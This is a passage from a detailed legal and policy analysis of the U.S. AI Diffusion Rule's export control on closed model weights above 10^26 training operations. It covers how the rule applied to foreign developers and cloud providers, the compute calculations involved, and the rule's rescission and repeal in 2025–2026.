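A Gulf developer with its own Nvidia cluster would have faced tighter limits. Its weights would also have been subject to the EAR, but the exception depended on where the recipient was headquartered. The developer could have sent its weights to a French company with secure storage, but it would have needed a licence, with a presumption of denial, to give them to a ministry in its own capital or move them to its own data centre in Kenya.

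The EAR treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as sending it to that person's country, which is called a deemed export or, outside the United States, a deemed reexport. BIS exempted permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the listed countries. The exemption did not cover Gulf companies, so letting an Indian engineer work with the weights could itself have required a licence.

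BIS's chip ceilings would not have made the weights rule redundant in the Gulf. The ceiling for a national validated end user in the first quarter of 2025 was 633 million TPP, or about 40,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about ten weeks. Validated end users needed BIS's permission to train a 4E091 model outside the listed countries. That condition might not have bound a company that had obtained its chips in other ways, but the weights rule still covered what it trained.

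The third developer is Chinese and rents Nvidia chips in a Southeast Asian data centre. According to Gibson Dunn, Chinese companies increasingly turned to overseas data centres after the chip controls of 2022 and 2023, a loophole that had troubled BIS for years. Paragraph (l) closed part of this loophole by controlling the weights trained on the rented chips. The weights are subject to the EAR because the chips are, whoever rents them. Downloading the weights to China is a reexport, for which BIS would presumptively deny a licence.

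Handing over the weights within Southeast Asia would probably need a licence too. In its guidance for American cloud providers, BIS described the provider as transferring the finished weights to the customer. On that view, a provider that gives the weights to the Chinese company's local subsidiary makes an in-country transfer. The case is less clear if the weights stay on the rented servers and customers use the model through an API. API access was unrestricted, but an engineer in Shenzhen who opened the weight file remotely would have received controlled technology in China.

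The fourth developer is Chinese and uses only Huawei's Ascend chips. It would be entirely outside U.S. law if those chips were developed and produced without U.S. technology, but BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warns that Chinese chips meeting the limits in 3A090 were likely developed or produced in violation of U.S. export controls. BIS issued the guidance on 13 May 2025, the day the Commerce Department announced the rescission. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as the named examples.

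General Prohibition 10 forbids dealing in an item connected with a violation, and it applies only to items subject to the EAR, according to the text quoted in Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025). If BIS was right that the prohibition covered Ascend chips, the chips met the chip test in paragraph (l), and so did weights trained on them. Two companies in Beijing would then have needed an American licence to transfer the weights between them. A Chinese company was unlikely to apply for one, and using the chips would already have put it in conflict with BIS.

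Many Chinese developers could have avoided all this by publishing their weights, as they often do.

### Mixed clusters

BIS didn't specify what share of a model's training had to run on controlled chips for paragraph (l) to apply. It set percentages elsewhere in the rule, for synthetic data and for fine-tuning, so the omission suggests that any share was enough. Law firms read the paragraph in much the same way. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* describes it as covering weights produced abroad "when using" advanced chips, Gibson Dunn refers to models trained "with the use of" them, and neither firm mentions a minimum.

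The best argument for a minimum number of chips is that the definition of "major component" requires equipment to be essential. A developer with 100 Nvidia chips and 24,900 others could say that it would have finished the run without the Nvidia chips. But no single chip is essential in a cluster of 25,000, even if Nvidia made them all, so applying the word to individual chips would exclude nearly every chip. BIS more likely meant that the type of equipment had to be essential.

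The table shows how the rule's text applies to the worked example, which has 9 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 1.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. "Other chips" are chips that fail the test in paragraph (l), such as H20s.

| Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Were the weights subject to the EAR? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other chips | Nvidia H100s | Yes. The model passed 10^26 operations on controlled chips. |
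| Nvidia H100s | Other chips | Probably. Controlled chips did most of the work, but the weights passed 10^26 on other chips. |
| Other chips, with 1% on H100s | Other chips | Probably, since BIS set no minimum share. |
| Other chips, with H100s used only to test saved versions | Other chips | Arguable. The definition of "major component" includes testing equipment. |
| Other chips | Other chips, with the finished weights quantized on H100s | Probably for the quantized copy, but not for the original. |

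The second row shows a gap in BIS's explanation. BIS's assurance about further training on unlisted hardware covers only weights already controlled under 4E091, and the weights in this row had taken only 9 × 10^25 operations when training moved off the H100s. The developer could argue that the other chips produced the controlled version. This argument is weakened by the fact that the final weights still depend on the pretraining, which the count includes.

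The last row follows WilmerHale's reading that the rule covers foreign weights trained, fine-tuned, quantized or "otherwise modified" on controlled equipment. Note 7 supports this reading by including modified weights among foreign-produced items. A developer that relied on Chinese or less powerful chips therefore had a reason to keep controlled chips out of every stage, including quantization.

Outsiders would have struggled to check any of this, because a model's weights don't reliably show which chips were used to train it. The evidence would have been in the developer's records of which jobs ran on which machines.

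### What a foreign developer had to find out

A developer outside the United States needed information from several parties before it could send its weights anywhere. It could usually calculate the number of training operations itself, but it might need another company's figures if that company's closed model had generated much of the developer's training data.

A seller relying on the licence exception had to give the chips' owner their classification code, but a developer that rented chips would have had to ask its cloud provider for it. The code alone wasn't enough to determine whether paragraph (l) applied, because the chips also had to be subject to the EAR.

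BIS offers suppliers a template certificate for such questions, in which a company official states that an item would be subject to the EAR if a later transaction met the conditions of a foreign direct product rule. The certificate is optional, and BIS doesn't regard it as the only step in a company's checks. It also predates the rule for weights. A developer that couldn't get a clear answer would have been safest assuming that any Nvidia data-centre chip above the limits in 3A090 was covered.

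The developer then had to investigate the recipient, including where its ultimate parent was headquartered and whether its storage met the security standards. BIS added the licence exception to the transactions for which companies must keep records, generally for five years under the EAR. BIS did not separately require developers to record their training operations, but a developer claiming that its model was below 10^26 operations, or that its chips were uncontrolled, would still have needed training logs to prove it.

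Paragraph (l) cites the wrong provision for how BIS would review an application. It refers readers to section 742.6(b)(10), which concerns chips and sets country ceilings in TPP, a measure that doesn't apply to weights. The policy for weights is in section 742.6(b)(14). BIS probably copied the reference from the chip rule, which opens with nearly identical wording. The mistake shouldn't have changed the outcome, because (b)(14) covers every application for a 4E091 item and the preamble confirms that foreign weights get the same treatment. But a developer in Abu Dhabi who followed the citation could have concluded that BIS would presume approval up to a ceiling, when it would presume denial.

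### BIS's reasons and the objections

BIS argued that the danger from stolen or diverted weights applies "with equal force" wherever the developer trained the model. BIS had also found that many foreign organisations training advanced models, or planning to, used chips made directly with U.S. technology. It wanted to reduce the risk that this technology would contribute to models that ended up with malicious users.

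The first reason is sound, but it doesn't explain why the United States should decide whether a French company may sell its model in Poland. The second, that the United States is responsible for what its technology makes possible, is weaker for weights than for chips. A chip factory uses American machines to make each chip, whereas the weights come from the French company's own research, data and engineering as well as from chips it bought lawfully. BIS might have replied that the listed countries had done more than others to prevent the diversion of controlled goods, and that a French company's sale to a country outside the group could undo that work.

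Gibson Dunn calls the scope of the rule "breathtaking". It reasons that most advanced chips depend on at least some U.S. technology and that earlier rules had already brought them under the EAR, so few closed models would fall outside the rule. This holds only for models above the training-compute threshold, which no known model had reached when BIS published the rule.

The firm also doubts that foreign developers would learn of the claim or submit to U.S. licensing, and thinks BIS has arguably expanded its use of foreign direct product rules faster than its ability to enforce them abroad. BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments, as U.S. export law allows, and the comment period closed on the day compliance was due. The lack of notice matters less for developers than for their customers, since a company that can pay for a training run of that size can afford an export lawyer.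 A Polish bank that receives weights from a French supplier has less reason to suspect that it could need a U.S. license to pass them to its Czech subsidiary.

Enforcement is the harder problem. Weights, unlike chips, can cross borders without passing through customs, and BIS would usually learn of a transfer only from a leak, an informant or the companies involved. BIS's main leverage over foreign developers was their need for more chips, since it could refuse licences or add a company to the Entity List. That would have worked on French and Gulf developers, which wanted to keep buying from Nvidia, but much less well on a Chinese developer that was already cut off from the best American chips and had little left to lose by ignoring the rule.

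## What exporters and cloud providers had to know and do

The rule affected two groups of companies when a closed model's training reached 10^26 operations and neither exclusion applied. Companies that held the weights, usually the developers, needed a licence or a licence exception to move them. Companies that owned chips, mainly cloud providers, had to avoid helping restricted customers train such models. Cloud providers had to judge a customer's operation count, usually before training had finished, whereas developers could calculate their own.

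### Sending the weights

Section 742.6(a)(13) required a licence to export, reexport or transfer 4E091 weights to any destination. BIS based this requirement on regional stability, one of the EAR's standard reasons for control, and added a separate anti-terrorism control for Iran, Syria and North Korea.

Showing the weights to a foreign employee is a deemed export, but BIS's exemption for permanent regular employees does not depend on nationality, so an American lab could have kept Chinese researchers working directly on its weights. Visiting academics and interns might not have qualified. The exemption covers only the requirement in paragraph (a)(13), so the anti-terrorism control could still have applied to an Iranian employee.

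Only one licence exception was available for weights, the Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) in section 740.27. According to AGORA's copy of the rule, it had three conditions:

1. The recipient, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters in a listed country.
2. The recipient was outside the countries of concern.
3. The recipient would store the weights in a facility that met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of Supplement No. 10 to Part 748, the security standards for validated end users.

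Gibson Dunn describes this as an exception for exporters headquartered in the listed countries, but under the rule's text it depends on where the recipient is headquartered. The difference often doesn't matter because the exporter and recipient are the same company, as when a developer copies weights from its servers in Virginia to its servers in São Paulo.

Under paragraph 14 of the storage standards, an operator would have needed security consistent with FedRAMP High, the U.S. government's strictest standard for cloud services that hold unclassified data, and yearly confirmation of compliance from an outside assessor. The paragraph also forbids windows in the server core and requires either a constant guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Paragraph 18 requires the operator to vet anyone with unescorted access and to exclude people who have worked for the government,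 military or intelligence services of a country of concern.

Paragraph 15 requires dedicated devices and limits on data rates. It also limits any interface fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months to offering access only through a narrow, reviewed API. Copying the example model's 1-terabyte file in six months takes only about 63 kilobytes a second, less than two high-quality music streams, so this restriction would cover almost any busy interface.

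BIS delayed compliance with these three paragraphs until 15 January 2026, so from May 2025 until then a developer could apparently have used the exception without meeting any of them.

These requirements did not affect customers who only used a model through an app or an API. BIS expected such access to spread the benefits of advanced models while the model weights stayed in secure locations.

### Which applications BIS would refuse

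A developer that couldn't use the exception had to apply for a licence, and law firms disagreed about how BIS would treat the application. A summary on the Trade Compliance Resource Hub reports a presumption of denial for every application involving 4E091 weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) also reports a presumption of denial, without distinguishing between countries. Gibson Dunn reports a presumption of approval for the listed countries, as does Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025).

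The disagreement comes from the preamble, which describes the license review policy in two ways. In one passage, BIS wrote that it would apply a presumption of denial to "every license application" for these weights, citing section 742.6(a)(12). One page later, it described a presumption of approval for the listed destinations and denial for all others, citing section 742.6(b)(14). The actual policy, in (b)(14), presumes denial only for end users headquartered outside the listed countries. The first passage was probably left over from an earlier draft, since it cites the wrong paragraph and contradicts the regulation. Gibson Dunn and Wiley therefore have the better reading.

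Their reading still goes a little further than the regulation. Paragraph (b)(14) doesn't mention approval, whereas the matching paragraph for chips expressly sets a presumption of approval for the listed countries. The preamble also sorts applications by destination, while the regulation sorts them by headquarters, so the two can give different answers, as the table shows for cases where the licence exception doesn't apply.

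| Recipient | Where the weights would go | Presumption in section 742.6(b)(14) | Presumption in the preamble's later passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American developer's data centre, below the security standards | Ireland | None stated | Approval |
| American developer's data centre, below the security standards | Brazil | None stated | Denial |
| French subsidiary of a Polish bank | France | Denial | Approval |
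| French company's office | China | None stated | Denial |
| Brazilian company | Brazil | Denial | Denial |

Where the regulation and its preamble conflict, the regulation prevails, so the Polish bank's subsidiary would have faced a presumption of denial. In cases that (b)(14) does not address, BIS would most likely have followed the preamble. For example, it is very unlikely that BIS would have approved a copy for an office in Shanghai just because the parent company was French.

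BIS licences for advanced chips would generally last one year and had to match a purchase order. The one-year limit didn't apply to model weights (4E091), so a licence for them would have lasted the EAR's usual four years. By the end of that period, the model would probably have been far behind the frontier.

### Renting out chips

A company that rents out chips provides infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The customer supplies the code and data and takes away the trained weights. BIS put three different duties on these companies, depending on where they got their chips and whether they had BIS's advance approval.

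The mildest measure was Red Flag 28, an addition to BIS's list of warning signs that should prompt a company to ask questions before going ahead with a transaction. It applied to anyone providing computing to help train a 4E091 model for a customer headquartered outside the listed countries. The provider should ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer that one was needed. BIS warned that if the weights were exported without a licence, the provider would "have aided and abetted" a violation.

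The preamble describes the case BIS had in mind, in which the American subsidiary of a foreign company trains a model in an American data centre and the provider hands over the weights. The weights are still in the country, but the subsidiary can send them to its parent in seconds. Linklaters' *From Chips to AI Models* concludes that the rule affected cloud providers only "to a limited degree". That is fair for this red flag, since a provider could still take the job.

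A foreign cloud provider that bought its chips under the AIA exception had a stricter duty. The owner of the chips had to sign a certificate promising, among other things, not to rent them out for training 4E091 models to anyone headquartered or located outside the listed countries, unless BIS authorised it. Because of the word "located", the promise also covered an American company's subsidiary in Brazil, which Red Flag 28 did not cover. BIS's preamble describes the promise as covering access "sufficient to train" such a model, which suggests a test of capacity. The certificate, which owners would have signed, refers to access "for training" one, which is a test of use.

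Validated end users accepted the strictest terms. Apart from the 25 percent allowance for fine-tuning, they needed BIS's authorisation under paragraph 7 of Supplement No. 10 to train 4E091 models outside the listed countries or to rent out computing for such training to companies headquartered outside them. They could still sell API access and rent out chips for running models. BIS promised not to prohibit those services unless it put equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States.

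If a company in Singapore wanted to rent enough chips to train a 4E091 model, a small American provider with chips in Virginia could accept after asking about exports. A provider in Paris that had bought its chips under the exception would need BIS's authorisation. A large American cloud company that was a validated end user would also need it, even for chips in Virginia, because paragraph 7 binds the approved company, its parents and its subsidiaries, with no exception for work done in the United States. The rule could therefore have sent such customers to American providers that had never sought BIS's approval.

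Paragraph 8 let validated end users store 4E091 weights outside the listed countries only if a company from a listed country owned or operated the facility and the facility met the requirements of the three security paragraphs. A Brazilian operator approved by BIS therefore couldn't store an American developer's weights in its own building in Brazil. The AIA exception doesn't mention who owns the facility. On a generous reading, an American developer could have stored its weights with a Brazilian operator that met the same standards but had never been through BIS's approval process. On a stricter reading, the operator would itself have obtained the weights, and the exception wouldn't apply.

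### Predicting the final count

Weights fell under 4E091 only after training had reached 10^26 operations, but a provider had to decide whether to accept a job before it started. All three duties therefore depended on a forecast of how much compute the job would use.

BIS could reasonably expect developers to have an estimate of total training compute, because they set a compute budget before training, but budgets change. The example model finished pretraining at 9 × 10^25 operations and crossed the threshold only during reinforcement learning. If the customer had planned the reinforcement learning beforehand, the provider was helping to train a 4E091 model from the first day. If the customer decided on it three months later, the provider's earlier answer was truthful when given but turned out to be wrong.

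A provider could also err by refusing a job that would not have produced a controlled model. A customer might plan for 1.2 × 10^26 operations but stop at 6 × 10^25 because the model was good enough or the money ran out. A provider that had turned the job down would have lost one of its largest customers.

How much a company had to foresee depended partly on how the EAR defines "knowledge". According to Steptoe, the term covers both positive knowledge that something exists or is substantially certain to happen and awareness of a high probability that it exists or will happen. In May 2025, BIS restated the related duties in the *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A company may not go ahead if it knows that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended, and it may not "self-blind" by deliberately not learning the facts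 to escape a licence requirement.

Under this standard, a provider didn't have to be certain about the final count, but it couldn't ignore obvious signs. Suppose a customer books 25,000 H100s for 105 days, as in the earlier example of a run that used 9 × 10^25 operations. From the booking alone, the provider would estimate between 6.7 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The provider probably wouldn't be aware of a high probability that the count would pass the threshold, but it would have good reason to ask what the customer plans to do next. If the customer says it is building a reasoning model and will do the reinforcement learning afterwards, the provider would find it hard to argue that it expected the count to stay below the threshold.

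Paragraph 7 and the certificate don't mention knowledge. As written, a validated end user broke its conditions and could lose its status if a customer's model passed 10^26 operations, whatever the customer had told it. BIS might not have punished an honest mistake, but a cautious operator would have wanted the customer's compute budget in the contract, with a right to stop the job if the customer exceeded it.

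### How many chips it takes

A provider could at least work out whether a customer had enough computing to reach the threshold. For TPP, BIS counted a multiplication and the following addition as two operations, as it did for training. A chip's TPP therefore converts directly into its peak speed:

peak operations per second = TPP × 10^12 ÷ bit length

Two published conversions are consistent with about 15,800 TPP per H100. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s, and Morrison Foerster cites a White House estimate that 26.9 million TPP equals roughly 1,700 advanced chips.

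Every buyer under the AIA exception had to sign the certificate, but BIS asked for a copy only when a buyer's cumulative total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. These chips have a combined peak of 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, they need about 180 days to perform 10^26 operations.

The next table repeats the calculation for other amounts in the rule. The 8-bit column is for a run that uses only 8-bit numbers, at the same utilisation.

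| Amount in the rule | TPP | H100s | Time to 10^26 in 16-bit | Time to 10^26 in 8-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly limit per buyer under License Exception LPP | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 4.7 years | 2.4 years |
| Level at which BIS received AIA certificates | 253 million | 16,000 | 180 days | 90 days |
| National validated end user, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 73 days | 37 days |
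| Ordinary licences for one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 58 days | 29 days |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 9 days | 5 days |

Training with 8-bit numbers halves the time but leaves a chip's TPP the same, so the limits on chips would have stayed the same. In practice, the reduction is smaller because developers keep some steps in 16 bits. Chips that can also train with 4-bit numbers would cut the time further, to as little as 45 days for 253 million TPP. Utilisation matters nearly as much. Over Epoch AI's typical range, the 180 days would become 240 at 30% utilisation and 146 at 50%.

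License Exception LPP (Low Processing Performance) let a buyer outside the countries of concern import a limited quantity of chips each year without a licence. BIS set the limit well below what it thought the most advanced models needed. One year's allowance of about 1,700 chips would take nearly five years to perform 10^26 operations, but the allowance renewed every calendar year. A buyer that took the full amount each January and kept all the chips running would reach 10^26 operations in about two years and seven months. A buyer that started in December and bought again a few weeks later would get there in about two years. By then, a model trained with that much compute would be well behind the frontier, though still above a fixed threshold.

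LPP buyers also promised less. They certified that they would comply with the yearly limit and the EAR's general prohibitions on uses and users, but made no promise about training 4E091 models or renting out chips for that purpose. For these buyers, the rule relied almost entirely on the quantity limit.

The reporting level for AIA certificates also left a gap. A cloud provider with 10,000 H100s could train a 4E091 model in about 290 days, but its signed certificate would not have reached BIS unless BIS asked to see it.

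### What a provider could see

A cloud provider can calculate a firm upper limit on a customer's training compute from the chips and hours it bills. At peak speed, 10^26 operations take about 28 million H100-hours in 16-bit arithmetic and about 14 million in 8-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, they take about 70 million. A customer that has used less than 14 million H100-hours can't have reached the threshold on those chips alone, so a provider would have to question only customers that have used more, and there would be very few of them.

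In May 2025 guidance to industry, BIS also recommended checking whether a data centre has the infrastructure to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025). Nvidia rates an eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts supports about 7,800 chips, not counting power for cooling. Those chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic.

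Telling training from other work is harder. In pretraining, thousands of chips run steadily for weeks and constantly exchange data, while a service answering customers has a load that varies with demand and needs less traffic between servers. A provider could notice these differences without reading the customer's data. They are less clear in reinforcement learning, where most of the chips may be generating text, as they were for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. A customer could also try to hide training by describing it as serving users, a use that paragraph 7 allowed.

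The bill also doesn't show how many operations count toward the training-compute threshold, because the provider can't tell a finished run from a discarded experiment and may not know whether the customer started from weights trained elsewhere. It would have to rely on the customer for this information.

Heim and Koessler worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* recommends checking the identity only of customers whose use exceeds a compute threshold, to spare smaller developers and most of the cloud business. It proposes using these checks to restrict only named entities of concern, such as those on the Entity List, because wider restrictions could make American providers less competitive. BIS adopted a much broader test that treated any customer headquartered outside 19 countries as a concern, even if no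 one suspected it of wrongdoing.

To apply that test, a provider had to identify the customer's ultimate parent, not just the company that signed the contract. Resellers added another layer between the provider and the user. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS listed as a red flag a cloud company that "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China.

### Splitting a run between providers

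The simplest way for a customer to keep cloud providers from detecting a model above 10^26 operations was to use two providers in turn. It could pretrain the example model with the first, download the weights at 9 × 10^25 operations, and do the reinforcement learning with the second. The first provider would see a run that stopped below the threshold, and the second would see only 1.5 × 10^25 operations of updates and the much smaller number used to generate text. Moving the partly trained weights between them needed no licence, since they weren't yet in 4E091.

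Moving a training run from one provider to another takes no new technology, since developers routinely save their weights and resume training from them. Splitting pretraining between two providers at the same time is much harder, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates over slower connections. A customer could also open accounts at one provider through several subsidiaries, though checking each account's ultimate parent company should catch that.

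The rule's wording covered a training run split between two providers. Paragraph 7 applied to training "in whole or in part", and Red Flag 28 to anyone who helped with training. The second provider was well placed to notice the split, because the customer would arrive with a terabyte of already trained weights. The obvious question was how many operations had gone into them, and a provider that deliberately didn't ask would risk a charge of self-blinding. The first provider had no such clue. If the customer said it would stop after pretraining, the provider could check only its own share of the operations.

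A regulator that received reports from every provider could add up the computing power a customer used across them. The Commerce Department had proposed a similar reporting requirement in January 2024. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* describes a rule under which American providers and their foreign resellers would verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also tell the government when foreign customers trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. These reports could have shown that the same customer was training with two companies.

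The AI Diffusion Rule required both national and universal validated end users to report their chips to BIS twice a year, but not their training runs or operations. National validated end users also had to list their current customers, so BIS might have spotted a customer on two national lists. It would have had no customer lists from universal validated end users, which were companies from the listed countries with approval to build data centres in many places, or from providers outside the programme. If a customer had split its training between two providers that submitted no list, only the customer would have known its total training compute.

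## The rescission and the threshold's legal status since May 2025

The Commerce Department announced the end of the AI diffusion rule on 13 May 2025, but BIS left 4E091 in the regulations until 19 November 2026. Until then, the published text required a licence or a licence exception to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations, although BIS had told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule. BIS has since adopted new controls on chips and data centres, with limits measured in chip capacity instead of training operations.

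### From announcement to repeal

Commerce's press release exists in two versions, one saying that the department "initiated a rescission" and the other that it "announced" one. Akin noted on 16 May that BIS had posted an updated release. "Initiated" was accurate, because Commerce still planned to formalise the rescission in a Federal Register notice and to issue a replacement rule later, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Baker McKenzie's *BIS begins rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) adds that the release gave no timeline or intended content for the replacement. News coverage often missed that the rescission had only been initiated. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, for example, reported that Commerce "has rescinded" the rule.

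The government planned a separate notice. Its 2025 regulatory agenda, a list of rules that agencies are working on, retitled the file "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", and the new title appears in the Federal Register's record of the original rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025). But BIS repealed the rule more than a year later, as part of a different rule.

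BIS has since amended the EAR without changing the threshold. On 15 January 2026, exactly a year after the AI diffusion rule appeared in the Federal Register, it published a rule on chip licences for China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). That rule changed parts 742, 744 and 748 but not part 774, which contains the control list. On 12 August 2026, *The Commerce Control List* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, still had the counting notes, including the definition of operations, the ten percent test for synthetic data and both exclusions. It also still allowed exporters to rely on opinions from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had renamed more than a year earlier.

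The repeal came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule mainly about Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, gives its place in the Federal Register. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists what BIS removed:

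- entry 4E091
- the foreign direct product rule for weights in section 734.9(l)
- License Exceptions AIA and LPP
- the authorisation for data-centre validated end users

BIS kept some of the 2025 changes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and an exception for chip manufacturing. The change to part 750 of the EAR, which covers how BIS processes applications and issues licences, may also have survived. The 2025 rule amended ten parts of the EAR, and the November rule amended the other nine, including the definitions in part 772, but not part 750.

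### A rule in force that nobody enforced

The AI diffusion rule took effect on 13 January 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, though its compliance dates came later. A rule that has taken effect stays in the regulations until the agency publishes another rule that changes it, so a press release can't remove it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, but this did not change which exports violated it. BIS could have amended the EAR to match this policy at any time, because export law lets it change the regulations without asking for comments first.

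If an American developer had sent the example model, trained with 1.05 × 10^26 operations, to the bank in Warsaw in March 2026 without a licence, the export would formally have violated the regulations. BIS would presumptively have denied a licence. The same export in December 2026 is lawful if there are no other concerns about the bank.

A developer that only copied weights to its own servers abroad could also have broken the rule without noticing. When the delayed security standards formally took effect on 15 January 2026, a site in São Paulo that didn't meet them would have become non-compliant, even though the weights hadn't moved.

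A small legal risk remained. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, and a repeal doesn't automatically excuse earlier violations. Kessler's instruction covered BIS officials, but the Justice Department brings criminal cases. Still, a company accused of such an export could have cited the public promise not to enforce the rule, and courts are reluctant to punish people for relying on an official assurance. BIS's November 2026 statement that the rule "has never been enforced" would also help the company.

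Private agreements were probably a more common problem. Many loan and supply contracts require a company to comply with the EAR, without an exception for provisions that BIS does not enforce. A developer that exported model weights above the threshold might have had to disclose the exports or ask the other party for a waiver. Morrison Foerster writes that it had been unclear since May 2025 whether parts of the rule that restated earlier BIS guidance were still valid.

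The November rule also gives exporters a reason to be careful with informal assurances. BIS had long advised that a company selling access to computing power wasn't exporting anything, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that its 2023 control on chips supplied "for an entity" from a country of concern always covered data centres where such an entity was the main remote user, and it advises companies that violated the control to disclose the violation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that this makes the ban retroactive. The dispute isn't a close parallel to the weights, because BIS had never promised not to enforce the 2023 chip control.

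### Why Commerce withdrew it

Commerce's stated reasons were about chips and diplomacy. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with other countries. Nvidia and AMD also argued that limits on chip sales could push countries toward Chinese suppliers. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they couldn't necessarily count on the United States for AI. The European Commission wanted EU countries to be able to buy American chips without limits.

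None of these objections mentions the 10^26 threshold, the counting notes or the weights. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) observed at the time that the administration's actions on chips didn't address some parts of the Biden rule, including its control on closed model weights. The pattern continued in 2026. When Commerce promised in March not to return to the framework, it called it "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous", in answer to a news report about chip exports. BIS's summary of the November rule announces the rescission in three sentences and doesn't mention weights. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), doesn't mention them either. ("Super intelligence" replaces "artificial intelligence" in these documents because of a presidential order.)

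Some of the case against the chip limits also applies to weights. A presumption of denial for Poland treated an EU member as a second-tier partner, as the chip ceilings did. But the weights control burdened such countries much less, because few models were above the threshold and customers could still use them through an API. Someone could therefore accept every reason Commerce gave for dropping the chip ceilings and still want some control on weights. Commerce didn't address that position in those statements.

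### Sixty-seven comments

The AI diffusion rule was an interim final rule, which an agency puts into effect first and opens to comment afterwards. The Federal Register lists 67 comments in the rule's docket, BIS-2025-0001. Commerce announced the rescission two days before the comment period closed. An agency usually answers comments in the preamble to a final rule, but BIS never issued a final version.

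Because of the repeal, exporters no longer need classifications that depend on open counting questions, such as whether the compute used to sample answers in reinforcement learning counts as training compute. BIS has little reason to publish a classification that would settle those questions.

BIS is accepting comments on the "revisions and additions" in the November rule until 19 January 2027, in docket BIS-2026-0628. Removing 4E091 is one of the revisions, so a commenter could ask BIS to restore this control on model weights with a better measure than training operations, though there is little sign that BIS would agree.

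### What still applies to unpublished weights

Unpublished weights are still covered by export law even without their own entry on the control list. The EAR classifies as EAR99 any item that is subject to the regulations but not on the list. The weights of a closed American model now normally fall in this category, unless another entry covers them, as one might for a model built to design a controlled weapon.

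Exporters can send EAR99 items to most places without a licence. The remaining restrictions depend on the recipient and the use:

- Embargoed destinations such as Iran, Cuba and North Korea generally need a licence.
- So do recipients on the Entity List.
- An exporter also needs a licence if it knows that the weights will help with nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons.
- The same applies to military-intelligence uses or users in countries of concern.

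BIS calls the restrictions on uses and users catch-all controls, because they can apply to items that no list entry names. They don't depend on how many operations a developer used to train a model. In principle, an American company could now send the weights of a closed model trained with 10^27 operations to an ordinary business in Shanghai without applying for a licence. Under 4E091, the company would have needed a licence, which BIS would have presumptively refused. Leading developers keep their weights secret, so the repeal mostly permits transfers they already avoid. The repeal matters more for careless storage, because no export rule now sets a security standard for the foreign facilities where American companies keep such weights.

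Weights trained abroad face even fewer restrictions. Without section 734.9(l), the French company from the earlier example can sell its closed model to the bank in Warsaw with no U.S. licence. BIS kept the worldwide rule for chips, so the company's Nvidia chips are still subject to the EAR, but the models it trains on them no longer are.

BIS issued a policy statement on training AI models the day Commerce announced the rescission. According to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the statement relies on the catch-all controls in part 744. For example, a company may need a licence to supply advanced chips to a cloud provider if it knows that the provider will use them to train a model for a Chinese company and that the model will serve weapons or military intelligence. BIS also warned American citizens and companies against supporting such training. According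 to Steptoe, the rescission did not affect the older chip controls.

The policy statement is based on the purpose of training rather than the amount of compute used. It therefore covers small models trained for a military purpose, which 4E091 did not. It does not cover the models 4E091 was written for, which are very capable and whose eventual users nobody can predict. A cloud provider's billing records don't show what a customer will do with a model, and a Chinese company can train a general-purpose model for commercial reasons and supply it to the military later.

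One set of licence conditions does restrict model weights directly. Under the January 2026 rule, exporters of certain chips to China must give BIS lists of some remote users and verify limits on transfers of model weights, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. These limits bind only people who use chips sold under such a licence.

### Control by letter

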